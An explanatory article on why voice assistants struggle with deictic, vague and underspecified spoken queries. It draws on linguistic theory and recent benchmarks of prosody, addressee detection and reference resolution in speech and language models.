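# Context dependence in spoken-language understanding: why deictic and underspecified queries remain hard for assistants

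## What context-dependent queries are and how an assistant handles one

A context-dependent query is a request whose words alone do not settle its meaning. Examples include "Show me recent photos," "Where was the last gas station?" and, when asked about a photo collection, "What percentage of people are wearing hats?" People often make such requests to each other and to voice assistants, the programs in phones, cars and speakers that answer spoken requests or act on them.

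These queries use simple words, but a program could not answer them from a perfect transcript alone, because the right answer changes with the situation. On the evening of a wedding, "recent photos" probably means photos of the wedding, but for someone who takes out a camera twice a year, it may include photos from last summer. A driver who asks about the last gas station at noon and again at one o'clock should expect two different places. The answer to the hats question depends on whether it refers to the album open on the screen or the whole library.

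### Expressions that depend on the situation

A deictic expression is a word or phrase, such as "now", "here", "this", "yesterday" or "I", that a listener interprets from the speaker's time, place or surroundings. The linguist Charles Fillmore observed in 1971, in *Lectures on Deixis*, that every language has such forms. A listener can interpret them only from a context that establishes who is taking part, where they are and when they are speaking. Someone who reads "back in an hour" on a shop door can't tell when the owner will return without knowing when the owner hung the sign.

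In 1934, the psychologist Karl Bühler named this anchor the origo. *I-now-here* (Bohnemeyer, 2021) explains that he pictured person, place and time as the three dimensions of a coordinate system centred on the speaker, with the origo as its zero point. The origo's time coordinate is the speech time, the moment when someone speaks the query, and "yesterday" means the day before that moment. An assistant has to use the user's origo, because a server in another time zone may already have a different "today".

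The philosopher David Kaplan's theory, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, explains how "I" and "here" can refer to different things on different occasions without having thousands of meanings. (Philosophers call such words "indexical" where linguists tend to say "deictic".) When Mary and John each say "I am a philosopher", they utter the same unambiguous sentence but say different things, and one may be right and the other wrong. Kaplan therefore separates two sorts of meaning. The *character* of "I" is the fixed rule of English that the word stands for whoever is speaking. Its *content* is whoever the rule picks out on a given occasion, Mary in one case and John in the other. A context, in this theory, has at least a speaker, a time, a location and a possible world, and the character works like a function that takes a context and returns the content.

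Assistants have little trouble with deictic words such as "I" and "tomorrow", because a simple rule determines what they refer to. For "tomorrow", the rule is to add a day to the current date. Kaplan called such words pure indexicals, because the speaker's intentions make no difference to what they pick out. He distinguished them from true demonstratives such as "that" and "she", which also need a pointing gesture or an intention to refer to a particular thing. The philosopher John Perry made a related distinction between narrow context, which contains only the speaker, the time and the location, and wide context, which also includes intentions and the assumptions that people in a conversation share. A phone can determine the narrow context fairly well from its user account, clock and satellite positioning, but no sensor can detect intentions or shared assumptions.

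The distinction between pure indexicals and demonstratives doesn't hold everywhere. Kaplan listed "here" and "now" among the pure indexicals but granted that their extent depends on what the speaker has in mind. "Here" may mean a room or a country, but satellite positioning gives only a point.

Philosophers disagree about what else is needed to determine what "that" refers to. Kaplan first said it was the speaker's pointing, and later the intention behind the pointing. Critics reply that if intention alone were enough, a speaker could refer to anything just by meaning to. Howard Wettstein proposed instead that what the word refers to depends on the cues that a competent and attentive listener would reasonably take the speaker to be using. Whether or not Wettstein's account is correct, it is the one an assistant can act on, because the assistant receives only cues.

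Anaphors are expressions that get their meaning from something said earlier in the conversation. In "Johnny was riding a bike. He was having a good time", "he" refers to Johnny. If the speaker said "he" while pointing at someone, the word would be deictic. The nearest name is not always the right referent. In "Phil tickled Stanley. Liz poked him", Liz may have poked Stanley too, or she may have poked Phil for tickling Stanley. The listener's choice depends on how they connect the two sentences. Reference resolution is the step that finds the referent of a deictic expression or an anaphor.

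The hats question contains no "this" or "it", but it still depends on context because of what philosophers call domain restriction, the unspoken limit on who or what a phrase such as "everyone" or "people" covers. "Every student has a pencil" is about one class when a first-grade teacher says it and about a different group when a proctor says it in an examination hall. *Is it too much to Ask, to Ask for Everything* gives the example "Everyone is tired, let's get to bed", which only someone being deliberately literal would take to be about everyone in the universe. Some philosophers, including Kent Bach and Scott Soames, hold that the pencil sentence always concerns every student in existence and that the speaker merely conveys something narrower. Others hold that the limit is part of the sentence's content. On either theory, an assistant needs the limit to calculate a percentage, because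 it determines the total to divide by.

### Ambiguous, vague and underspecified

In everyday English, people call almost any unclear remark "ambiguous." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness and from missing detail. "Bat" is ambiguous because it can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. "Bald" is vague because it has one meaning but no sharp boundary, so some heads are borderline cases. "I am going to visit one of my sisters" is neither ambiguous nor vague, since its meaning is clear, but it doesn't specify which sister.

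An underspecified query omits information needed to settle on one interpretation. For example, an order for filet mignon doesn't specify whether the meat should be cooked or raw. The person filling the order has to know which the customer wants, and usually infers it from the setting without noticing that anything was left out. A customer expects the meat cooked in a restaurant but is happy to get it raw at a butcher's. Much of an assistant's work consists of using context to fill gaps in the same way.

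The distinction matters because an assistant has to handle each problem differently. With an ambiguous word such as "last", which could mean the latest station passed or the final one on a stretch of road, it has to pick a meaning, and the wrong pick may make the answer useless. With a vague word such as "recent", it has to draw a line somewhere, but a slightly misplaced line does little harm. With an underspecified phrase such as "percentage of people", which doesn't specify whether someone who appears in three photos counts once or three times, it has to supply the missing detail or work out that the detail makes no difference. One query can combine these problems, and each interpretation it allows is called a reading.

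### From sound to answer

Suppose a user says "show me recent photos" to a phone. Designs differ in how they process that second or two of audio. In a cascade, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio and passes only the text to a language model. A speech language model takes the audio directly, typically as audio tokens, which are numerical codes for short slices of sound. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, offers both designs and a third, in which a model named GPT-Live keeps up the spoken conversation while a separate backend does the reasoning and uses the tools. The cascade lets developers inspect the text between stages. The split design adds another point where information can be lost, because the conversation so far has to be passed to the backend.

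The assistant then gathers context. The transcript contains no date, so the assistant needs the speech time, and it may need the location, the contents of the screen and the earlier turns of the conversation. Siri AI is a current example. Apple (2026) announced it in June and released it in beta on 14 September, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context* (2026). A component called the system orchestrator draws on Spotlight, the device's search index. Siri AI can use messages, emails and photos as personal context, and it can answer questions about what is on the screen. One of Apple's examples is a request for photos with friends and family "from a recent trip". Third-party apps contribute personal context only if their developers have integrated them with Spotlight.

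The assistant then has to choose one interpretation, such as all photos taken since last Saturday, and turn it into an operation a computer can execute, in this case a search with a start date, an end date and a sort order. Finally, it shows the result or, if it could not choose an interpretation, asks the user a question.

These steps predate current language models, and an older system shows them more clearly. Alshawi, Carter and colleagues (1992) described CLARE, a program that answered typed English questions about a database of projects and payments. CLARE first translated a question into a logical notation with gaps for whatever depended on context. It filled the gaps by reference resolution, ranked the possible interpretations with preference scores, and printed a paraphrase of the best one. It built and ran a database query only after the user confirmed the paraphrase.

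In the published transcript, a user asks how many payments on a project called CLAM-BAKE were made in 1990 and gets the answer 45. The user then asks, "And last year?" CLARE expands this into a full question about CLAM-BAKE payments in 1991 and answers 10, with a warning that the information may be incomplete because the records stop on 1 April of that year. "And 1989?" is harder to interpret because the program can take 1989 as a year or as an account number, and can substitute it for different parts of the earlier question. The readings it offers include payments made in 1989 and two that hardly any human listener would notice: "1989 payments" made in 1991, and payments made in account 1989.

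CLARE worked only on narrow databases whose contents its developers had described by hand. A language model can handle a much wider range of data, but when it turns a transcript directly into a search call, it makes the same choices without showing them to the user. The user sees a grid of photos and has to guess which dates the assistant searched.

### The choice of a reading as a probability

One formula describes the choice of a reading, whatever machinery carries it out:

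P(reading | words, context) ∝ P(words | reading, context) × P(reading | context)

The left side is the probability that the user meant a certain reading, given what the user said and the situation. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the products on the right, computed for every candidate reading, become probabilities once they are scaled to add up to one. The formula is Bayes' rule without its denominator, P(words | context), which is the same for all readings and so does not affect their ranking.

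P(reading | context) is the prior, the probability that a user in this situation wants a particular thing, judged before the user speaks. Just after a trip, a user is likely to want to see the trip's photos. P(words | reading, context) is the probability that a user who wanted that thing would use these words. A user who wanted only today's photos could easily have said "today's photos", so the choice of "recent" counts somewhat against that reading.

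The formula comes from the Rational Speech Act framework, which is used in research on how people understand each other. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) gives an example in which a speaker uses one word to single out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. The speaker says "blue", which literally fits the blue square and the blue circle equally well. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. In the model, this speaker says "circle" two times out of three and "blue" one time out of three. A speaker who meant the blue square has no such word, since "blue" and "square" each fit two objects, and so says "blue" half the time. With equal priors, the listener compares 1/2 with 1/3 and infers a 60 percent chance that the speaker means the blue square and a 40 percent chance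 that the speaker means the circle.

A strong enough prior reverses the result. If the listener has reason to think, before hearing anything, that there is an 80 percent chance the speaker wants the circle, the products are 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.10 for the square and 0.8 × 1/3 ≈ 0.27 for the circle. The circle is now more likely, at about 73 percent. In this example, the two shapes are equally likely when the prior for the circle is 60 percent.

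The model also accounts for the brevity of the queries. Its speaker weighs how likely an utterance s to succeed against what it costs to say:

P(utterance | meaning) ∝ exp(α × [log P(meaning | utterance) − cost(utterance)])

Here P(meaning | utterance) is the chance that a listener who takes the words literally arrives at the right meaning, and α sets how strictly the speaker picks the best option. "Photos taken on this phone since last Saturday" is more likely to be understood correctly than "recent photos", but it takes longer to say, and few people bother if they expect the shorter phrase to work. That expectation causes problems for assistants, because people phrase requests for a listener who shares their situation, and an assistant may share very little of it. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) points out that listeners with different priors can interpret the same message differently, and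 that words that are clear to one may leave another uncertain.

### Three ways to fail

An assistant may not have captured the context a query needs. Stawarska (2008), in *‘You’ and ‘I’, ‘Here’ and ‘Now’*, discusses what the linguist John Lyons called the "canonical situation of utterance", in which the participants are all present, can see one another, and perceive the gestures that go with the words. Deictic expressions work very well in that situation, but a phone in a pocket lacks these conditions. If nothing has recorded the car's route, the assistant cannot infer which gas station the driver passed twenty minutes ago. In terms of the formula, the context to the right of the bar is incomplete, and the remedy is a sensor, a log, a permission or a connection to another app.

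A model can also have the context it needs and still misuse it. Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025), in *Un-considering Contextual Information*, tested four models from 2024 on 1,600 multiple-choice questions about "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow". Each question came with a short story leading up to a sentence such as "Peter says that I am smart", where "I" is the person speaking, or to the same sentence with Peter's words in quotation marks, where "I" is Peter. Grammar alone decides the answer, but half of the stories suggested the wrong one. The models averaged 99 percent on "I" outside quotation marks. On "here" outside quotation marks, they relied almost entirely on the story, scoring above 96 percent when it suggested the right answer and below 2 percent when it suggested the wrong one. For "tomorrow", with or without quotation marks, they chose the day after the speaker's today 83 to 100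 percent of the time, which is correct only without quotation marks.

These scores are out of date, and the test doesn't closely reflect ordinary use because few requests to an assistant contain reported speech, but the kind of error is still worth knowing about. In the paper's opening illustration, a speaker in Los Angeles uses the word "here", and the model recommends Central Park and the Statue of Liberty. The fault lies in how the model weighed the information it had, so a better sensor would not have helped.

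The remaining cause is that the query's own words allow several readings, even for a listener who has all the context. A careful person with the entire photo library, the date and a view of the user's screen may still have to ask whether a woman who appears in three photos counts once or three times. The products for the two readings are close, and more data or a better model may not separate them. The assistant can ask the user which reading they meant, or it can pick one and tell the user which it chose.

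Giving the same query to a person helps show why an assistant failed. If the person can interpret it correctly from exactly what the assistant received, the assistant misused its context. If the person succeeds only after getting more facts about the situation, the assistant lacked those facts. If the person is still unsure with all the facts, the query itself allowed more than one reading.

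## What the voice carries that a transcript loses

The transcript in a cascade records the user's words but very little of their prosody, which is the pitch, loudness and timing of speech, including pauses. Unlike pointing and gaze, prosody does reach the microphone. When prosody clarifies something the words leave unclear, the cascade captures the context it needs but discards it during transcription.

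### What a listener gets from the sound

Speakers stress a word mainly by changing its pitch, loudness and length. *StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) gives the example "I didn't take your book." Stressing "I" implies that someone else took it, while stressing "book" implies that the speaker may have taken something else. Stress can also change the meaning of a request to an assistant. A user who sees old pictures on the screen and says "show me *recent* photos" is correcting the assistant. In the hats question, stress can hint at what the percentage is taken of.

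Pauses show which words belong together. Suppose a user says "Show me photos of Anna and Tom's kids." Without a pause, the phrase most naturally means the children Anna and Tom have together. With a pause after "Anna", it means Anna herself and Tom's children. The assistant should run a different search in each case.

Pitch can turn a statement into a question. "You're leaving already" has the word order of a statement, and in speech only the rising pitch shows that the speaker is asking. Timing helps a listener judge whether someone has finished talking or is still looking for a word.

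### How much the sound adds to the words

These examples were chosen because the words alone are ambiguous. To find out how much prosody adds in ordinary speech, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, measured it in bits. A yes-or-no matter with even odds holds one bit of uncertainty. Mutual information, written MI, is the amount of uncertainty about one thing that disappears when another becomes known. They trained some classifiers on transcripts and others on recordings, and took the difference:

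MI(Y; A | T) = MI(Y; A) − MI(Y; T)

Y is the feature to be guessed, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic, A is the audio, and T is the text. Because the audio also contains the words, subtracting the text's contribution leaves roughly what the prosody adds.

For sarcasm in television comedies, the text removed about 0.02 bits of the one bit of uncertainty, and the audio removed about 0.22. For emotion in podcasts, the audio also carried more than ten times as much information as the text. It carried only 2.4 times as much about whether a sentence was a question, because English word order ("Are you coming") already marks most questions.

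The classifiers saw each sentence without the surrounding conversation, and the text classifiers were versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Both choices make the words look less informative than they are. Given a written conversation, a text model can often infer which word of the next sentence the speaker would stress. In *Knowing What to Stress*, a 2026 benchmark of this task, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the intended word 88 percent of the time. But a request to an assistant often comes with no conversation before it, so there may be nothing to infer the stress from.

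Prosody adds less information about how words group together. In *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure*, Min, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the grammatical structure of sentences from pauses, word durations, or the words themselves. In spontaneous conversation, the words removed about 86 percent of the uncertainty about the full structure. Pauses or durations alone removed about 10 percent at best, and adding them to the words gave no measurable improvement.

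That result may be too pessimistic. Some of the estimated information gains were negative, which true gains can't be, so the models were probably combining the two inputs badly. The study also left out pitch. It suggests that prosody works like an error-correcting code, repeating what the words convey so that a listener who misses some of them can still recover the meaning. This redundancy could help assistants, since speech recognisers also miss words.

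Sarcasm and emotion rarely change which photos a search should return. Stress and grouping can, but the words or the situation will usually give the same answer. For the three queries followed here, prosody probably matters in a minority of cases, such as corrections and contrasts, where it may be the only evidence of what the speaker meant.

### What survives each stage

A cascade loses most prosody in its first step, transcription, because ordinary spelling does not record stress or melody. If the recogniser adds punctuation, a pause may survive as a comma and a rising tone as a question mark. The language model cannot check the text against the recording.

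A speech language model processes the audio without first transcribing it. In a common design, an audio encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, a projector converts these into a form the language model accepts, and the language model produces the answer. Prosody can get through all three parts, but it doesn't always affect the answer.

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) traced speaking style through three open speech language models, using recordings of the same sentences spoken in seven styles, including whispered, laughing and sad. At each layer, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the style from the model's internal activations. They then asked the models to describe the speaker's tone. With seven styles, guessing would be right 14 percent of the time.

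| Style correctly identified (%) | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a probe, best encoder layer | 82 | 84 | 85 |
| By a probe, end of the language model | 78–80 | 74 | 60 |
| By the model's own answer | 20 | 54 | 23 |

The largest drop comes at the end, between what a probe can read from the model and what the model answers. Chroma-4B called "Go to hell!" angry in all seven styles, including the laughing one. Qwen2.5-Omni did best. Koduru and colleagues credit its training to produce speech as well as text, which is plausible, but the models differ in other ways too. Koduru and colleagues also probed Whisper, a recogniser often used in cascades, and could read the style from its last encoder layer 83 percent of the time. A recogniser of this kind therefore encodes much of the prosody but outputs only the words.

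### Small words, hesitations and corrections

The words that tie a query to its situation are often short, like "this", "last" and "was". Speakers also tend to put little emphasis on function words, the class that includes "this" and "the". In the audiobook recordings used in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), 9 percent of function words had the highest of three levels of emphasis, compared with 42 percent of content words.

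Word error rate, the usual score for a speech recogniser, counts every word equally. Transcribing "this photo" as "the photo" is one error, the same as mishearing an "um", but it loses the reference to the screen. Transcribing "Where was the last gas station?" as "Where's the last gas station?" may turn a question about the road behind into one about the road ahead. Both incorrect transcripts read naturally, so the text gives the language model no sign of a mistake.

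People also hesitate and change their minds while speaking. Min and colleagues found a repeated word or a filler such as "um" in about a fifth of the sentences in their conversation data. Fillers do little harm if the system ignores them. Corrections are harder, because the transcript contains both the old value and the new one. *DRIVE* (Chavda, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025), a project that generates artificial in-car dialogues, includes the example "Turn left—no, wait, I mean right." In "photos from last, no, this weekend", the word "no" signals that "this" replaces "last". If a clean-up step deletes it as a hesitation, the language model receives "last this weekend", which leaves the dates ambiguous.

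*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tested such corrections in natural speech. The benchmark has 452 unscripted conversations of three to eight turns, recorded by 47 people. Each model received the same conversation history and answered the last turn. Some tasks required it to remember details or follow earlier instructions. The Voice Editing tasks contained changes of mind, such as "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six." Another language model graded each answer against a human-written list of requirements, and an answer passed only if it met all of them.

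The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed 55 percent of the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 47 percent, GPT-4o Audio Preview 25 percent and GPT Realtime 23 percent, all with text output. On Voice Editing, Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed 50 percent, while the average across all systems was 18 percent. These results are a year old. They also don't show how often assistants fail in daily use, because the benchmark includes only conversations in which contributors kept talking until GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro made a mistake.

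The researchers also replaced the human recordings with a synthetic voice reading a transcript of them, which removed many of the hesitations. With text output, the average pass rate on Voice Editing rose from 30 to 34 percent for the models in this comparison. The untidiness of real speech therefore lowers the pass rate somewhat, but most of the difficulty remains when the speech is clean, because keeping track of several changes is itself hard.

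*Audio MultiChallenge* also compares direct systems and cascades fairly, because it tests some models twice, once on the audio and once on a Whisper transcript. Comparisons between different language models are harder to interpret. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) compares newer direct systems such as GPT Realtime 2 with cascades built on GPT-4o, so a gap between them could be due to the cascades' older language model.

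On the 385 conversations that didn't depend on sounds or interruptions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed 56 percent from audio and 50 percent from the transcript. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, did better from the transcript, passing 46 percent against 42 from audio. GPT-5, which had only the transcript, passed 51 percent and beat every system that took audio directly except Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On the other 67 conversations, where the answer could depend on tone of voice, background noise or an interruption, Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed 49 percent from audio and 34 percent without it. At the end of 2025, a cascade with a strong language model was therefore competitive for most requests, but its disadvantage was greatest when the necessary information was in the sound.

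### Tests of pronunciation, pauses and stress

Those conversations mix many difficulties, but two other benchmarks isolate prosody. They use sentences that could have two meanings in writing, and the speaker's delivery shows which one is intended.

*DEBATE* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,001 Mandarin sentences whose meaning depends on how they are spoken, with recordings of each by ten native speakers. In 200 of them, the meaning depends on how the speaker pronounces a character. For example, 重 is pronounced one way when it means "heavy" or "serious" and another when it means "again", so a transcript in characters loses the difference. In 401 sentences, the meaning depends on a pause. In the remaining 400, it depends on stress or intonation. One phrase, for example, can mean either that the speaker has remembered something or that the speaker wants to get up, depending on which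 part is stressed.

The models heard a recording and chose between two meanings, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best scores were 66 percent for pronunciation (Qwen2.5-Omni), 68 percent for pauses (Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemini 2.0 Flash, almost level) and 59 percent for stress (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Qwen2-Audio scored 52 percent on stress, close to guessing. Three volunteers did better than all the models on a sample of 50 recordings of each type. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the order of the scores is more useful than their exact values. A pause is a gap with a clear start and end, while stress combines pitch, loudness and length and has to be judged against the neighbouring words.

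*StressTest* asks the same kind of two-choice question in English, with sentences such as the one about the book. A professional actor recorded each sentence in at least two ways. Individual listeners chose the intended meaning 93 percent of the time, and the majority of three listeners did so 96 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78 percent, GPT-4o's audio version 69 percent and Qwen3-Omni 65 percent. The other off-the-shelf speech models scored between 49 and 57 percent.

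Yosha and colleagues also built a cascade that keeps the stress. Its recogniser, WhiStress, outputs a transcript and a list of the stressed words, and an ordinary text model reads both. With GPT-4o as the text model, the cascade scored 83 percent, well above the audio version of GPT-4o. With the correct stress labels, GPT-4o scored 86 percent. It could evidently infer what the stress implied when its input identified the stressed words.

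The speech models were weakest at finding the stressed word. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked about three quarters of the stressed words, but only 36 percent of the words it marked were stressed. After Yosha and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio on about 17,000 synthetic recordings, its score rose from 53 to 86 percent. The model also improved on a second set of recordings with four speakers, where it scored 88 percent. Both sets contain only sentences picked because stress changes their meaning, and a user talking to a phone may stress words less clearly than an actor.

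Developers can add prosody to a transcript instead of choosing between bare words and raw audio. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *PROSODYLM* that many of the codes speech models use for sound preserve content better than they preserve prosody. Their model receives a transcript followed by five values for each word: its duration, its loudness, and the range, middle and slope of its pitch. After training on about 30,000 hours of audiobooks, it could recognise stress and emotion without specific training on either task.

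### Information that models hold but do not use

A model that answers a question about stress or tone incorrectly may have failed to detect the sound, misidentified it, or identified it correctly but not used it in the answer. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tried to distinguish these failures in four audio models from 2025. They used recordings in which the words stay the same but the speaker's prosody changes, turning a statement into a question or a happy sentence into a sad one.

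For each combination of model and recordings, researchers checked whether the right category could be read from the late layers of the language model, and compared the model's answers with those it gave when the prompt described the prosody in words. The category was readable in eight of eleven combinations, but in seven of those eight, the model's answers were worse than those it gave with the written description. One model, Phi-4-multimodal, lost emotion in its audio encoder, so some failures start before the language model.

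They then edited the models' internal numbers at a single layer, adding the pattern that goes with, say, a question. The answers shifted towards "question" as predicted, which shows that the stored information can influence the output. But the edit shifted answers in one direction generally and did not make the models correct on each recording, so it is far from a fix.

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reported a similar gap, mostly in models that read only text. The models had to sort every word of an audiobook sentence into three levels of emphasis, with labels computed from the recording. Emphasis here means how much a word stands out in the sound, whether or not the narrator intended a contrast. Giving each word its most common label was right 62.0 percent of the time.

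When asked for the labels, Qwen3.8 27B was right 58.6 percent of the time, or 62.0 percent after seeing 500 examples. A probe on its internal activations reached 66.7 percent. The same probe on the model's first layer, which represents each word without its context, reached only 62.9 percent, so learning which words tend to be emphasised can't fully explain the probe's accuracy. The difference of almost four points must come from contextual information the model had computed about the sentence, and its answers reflected only part of that information.

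The differences are small because text alone limits how well a model can predict the labels. The best text model reached 68.8 percent, and two people reading the same passage received the same label on only 64 percent of the words. A classifier using Whisper's encoder reached 84.7 percent because it used the audio of the specific reading being labeled. The labels were computed from the same recordings, which gave audio a built-in advantage.

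The study tested only one speech language model, Qwen2-Audio, from 2024. A classifier on its audio encoder was right 84 percent of the time, but the model's own answers were right only 39 percent of the time, below the 48 percent it would have scored by always choosing the most common label. When allowed to answer freely, the model mostly repeated the words without labelling them, so part of the failure was in following instructions. The three studies suggest that a better microphone or encoder would fix only some of these errors, and that models also need training that rewards them for using prosody.

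### Deciding whether to act

The voice also helps show whether a request is meant for the assistant. A user may mutter "I should delete those photos" without wanting anything deleted, and someone else in the room may say a command. *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) introduces VGBench, which tests this with 1,018 items. For each item, a model can stay silent, use a tool or give a spoken-style answer.

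In the 223 self-talk recordings, a person thinks aloud in words that sound like a command, and the model should stay silent. In the 395 side-talk recordings, a person says one thing to the assistant and another to someone nearby, and the model should respond only to the first. The other 400 items are pairs made with synthetic voices. In one version, the user gives a command from close by. In the other, a different voice says the same words from farther away after a 0.6-second gap, and the model should do nothing.

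| Correct (%) | Self-talk | Side-talk | Bystander's command | User's command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 69 | 32 | 7 | 80 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 57 | 39 | 1 | 77 |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 31 | 38 | 14 | 53 |
| Nemotron-Omni | 29 | 33 | 0 | 84 |
| Step-Audio-R1.1 | 22 | 41 | 1 | 96 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 1 | 36 | 0 | 0 |

Step-Audio-R1.1 chose the right tool for 96 percent of the user's commands but stayed silent for only 1 percent of the bystander's. Kimi-Audio-7B ignored the bystander most often, but it also missed nearly half of the user's commands. Audio Flamingo 3 scored zero on the user's commands because it wrote its tool calls in a format the test didn't accept. Even Gemini-3.8-flash, a 2026 model, almost never stayed silent when the bystander spoke.

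Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-Omni on four fifths of the items, plus examples from another dataset, and tested it on the remaining fifth. It now stayed silent for 91 percent of the bystander's commands, up from none, and still chose the right tool for every command from the user. Its score on self-talk rose only from 50 to 52 percent, and to 60 after a further round of training. The bystander differs from the user in voice, distance and timing, which a model can learn from the sound. A user thinking aloud has the same voice at the same distance, so the model has to judge from the wording and delivery whether the user wants something done.

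The 91 percent figure may not carry over to real rooms and cars. The training and test items shared the same small set of synthetic voices, and the trained model used distance as one of its cues. When the researchers made the user's own voice sound far away, the model ignored 60 percent of the commands. Ignoring them was correct under the benchmark's rules, but distance would help little in a car, where a passenger who asks the driver "Where was the last gas station?" may be as close to the microphone as the driver is.

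## Finding what "it", "this" and "that" refer to

Once an assistant has recognized a user's words and knows they were addressed to it, it has to find what they refer to. Suppose someone says "show me recent photos" and then "send that one to Tom." "That one" may be a photo the user and the assistant have just discussed, a photo in the grid on the screen or, if the user is wearing smart glasses, a print on the wall. The same words can therefore require evidence from the conversation, the screen or the physical scene.

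### In the conversation

When the user or the assistant has already mentioned the referent, a common approach is query rewriting, which uses the earlier text to turn a follow-up into a question that makes sense on its own. *Contextual Rephrasing in Google Assistant* (Boffy and Pieraccini, 2022) described how Google did this at the time. A user asks "Who wrote Romeo and Juliet?", hears the answer, and then asks "When?" The assistant rewrites the follow-up as "When did William Shakespeare write Romeo and Juliet?", taking the title from the first question and the name from its own answer.

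Google's system generated several candidate rewrites of a query. Some generators applied grammar rules, such as replacing a pronoun with an earlier noun phrase. Others combined key words from the old and new queries into questions that many people had asked before. The rest were neural networks, including some that only edited the existing text, which kept them from inserting unrelated material. A separate model then scored the candidates so the system could choose among them. The scores were partly based on whether the new query looked incomplete, whether its topic matched the previous one, how much of the context a candidate preserved and whether the candidate was grammatical.

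Suppose a user with a wedding album open asks "What percentage of people are wearing hats?" and follows the answer with "And sunglasses?" Under this method, one candidate leaves the query unchanged, which might produce a web search for sunglasses, but it should score badly because the query looks incomplete. Another replaces hats with sunglasses: "What percentage of people are wearing sunglasses?" A third combines them: "What percentage of people are wearing hats and sunglasses?" The replacement is more likely than the combination, since a user who wanted people wearing both would probably have said "both".

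But even the right rewrite leaves out the wedding album, because the album was on the screen and nobody said "wedding". A rewrite that draws only on the conversation is a complete sentence, but it still lacks the domain restriction missing from the original question.

The main advantage of rewriting is that it produces ordinary text, so components that handle ordinary queries can use it without being modified. CLARE, the database program from 1992, filled the same gaps in its own logical notation, which only CLARE could use.

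Google's example depends on the previous exchange. People also shorten their requests over weeks of talking to the same listener, because they expect the listener to remember. In *PEC-Home*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can understand these shortened requests. They built a simulated home with twelve types of device and had GPT-4o write commands at four levels of completeness. At level 1, a user asks the assistant to set the bedroom air conditioner to 26 degrees at 10 p.m. Level 2 omits the room. Level 3 also omits the operation and its settings, and asks only for something comfortable. Level 4 names the device and little else, as in "Could you take care of it for me tonight?"

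The dataset has 1,780 such sequences in two groups. In one, three people with different tastes share a home, so the meaning of "comfortable" depends on who is speaking. In the other, a user's preferred setting changes with conditions in the home. A model passed if it produced the device operation the user wanted. In some runs, the model could also retrieve earlier dialogues.

| GPT-4o, correct operations (%) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
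|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared home, no history | 56 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared home, with history | 93 | 93 | 76 | 56 |
| Changing preferences, with history | 92 | 88 | 61 | 51 |

The scores near zero don't show poor understanding, because nobody could infer 26 degrees from "take care of it" without having heard the earlier requests. The model got only 56 percent of complete commands right, probably because it had trouble writing the operations. With a few worked examples, it got 93 percent of the complete commands right in the changing-preferences group, but still less than 2 percent at level 4.

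GPT-4o failed on almost half of the shortest commands, even though the history supplies the missing facts. Part of the difficulty is finding the right dialogue. When Shan and colleagues filled the memory with irrelevant dialogues, accuracy on short commands dropped for every method they tried. The system also has to recognize when it needs the memory. Sasha, an earlier smart-home system that they ran on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, decides whether to consult its memory. In the shared home, it got 43 percent of the level 4 commands right but only 23 percent of the level 2 commands, which lack only the room. Those commands look complete, so Sasha often didn't check its memory.

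Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) helped small models with complete commands but not with the shortest ones. This makes sense, because a user's preferred temperature has to come from that user's history, not from training on other people's histories.

The scores are partly out of date. The models are from 2024, and the researchers left out reasoning models because they respond too slowly for a home assistant. The commands are also wordier than real ones. Their average length falls only from 42 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 28, while a person who has made the same request for a month might just say "the AC". Even an attentive housemate may not know what "take care of it" means, so 100 percent is probably not a realistic target at level 4.

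### On the screen

A rewritten query describes its referent in words, and a description is a poor way to pick out one photo in a grid of forty. In "Send the photo of Anna to Tom", for example, "the photo of Anna" may match a dozen of them. The assistant needs to link "that one" to a particular file.

*MARRS* (Ates, Bhargava and colleagues, 2023) describes an Apple system that produces both rewrites and links, using three small neural networks and some hand-written rules. One network, the *mention detector*, looks for phrases that need a referent, such as "this house" in "How big is this house". It classifies every run of words in the request as a mention or not. The network doesn't receive the contents of the screen, so a rule also checks whether the request contains the name of something on it. For example, "Call customer support" has no "this" or "that", but it may refer to a phone number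 on the screen with that label.

If the detector finds a mention, the *mention resolver* compares it with each candidate by category, location and text. Category helps because "call" goes with a phone number and not an address. Location helps with phrases like "the bottom one", and text helps with phrases like "the one on Homestead Road". The resolver weights each comparison according to the wording of the request and selects every candidate whose total score passes a threshold as a referent. Candidates can also come from the background. If an alarm is ringing, "switch it off" probably refers to the alarm.

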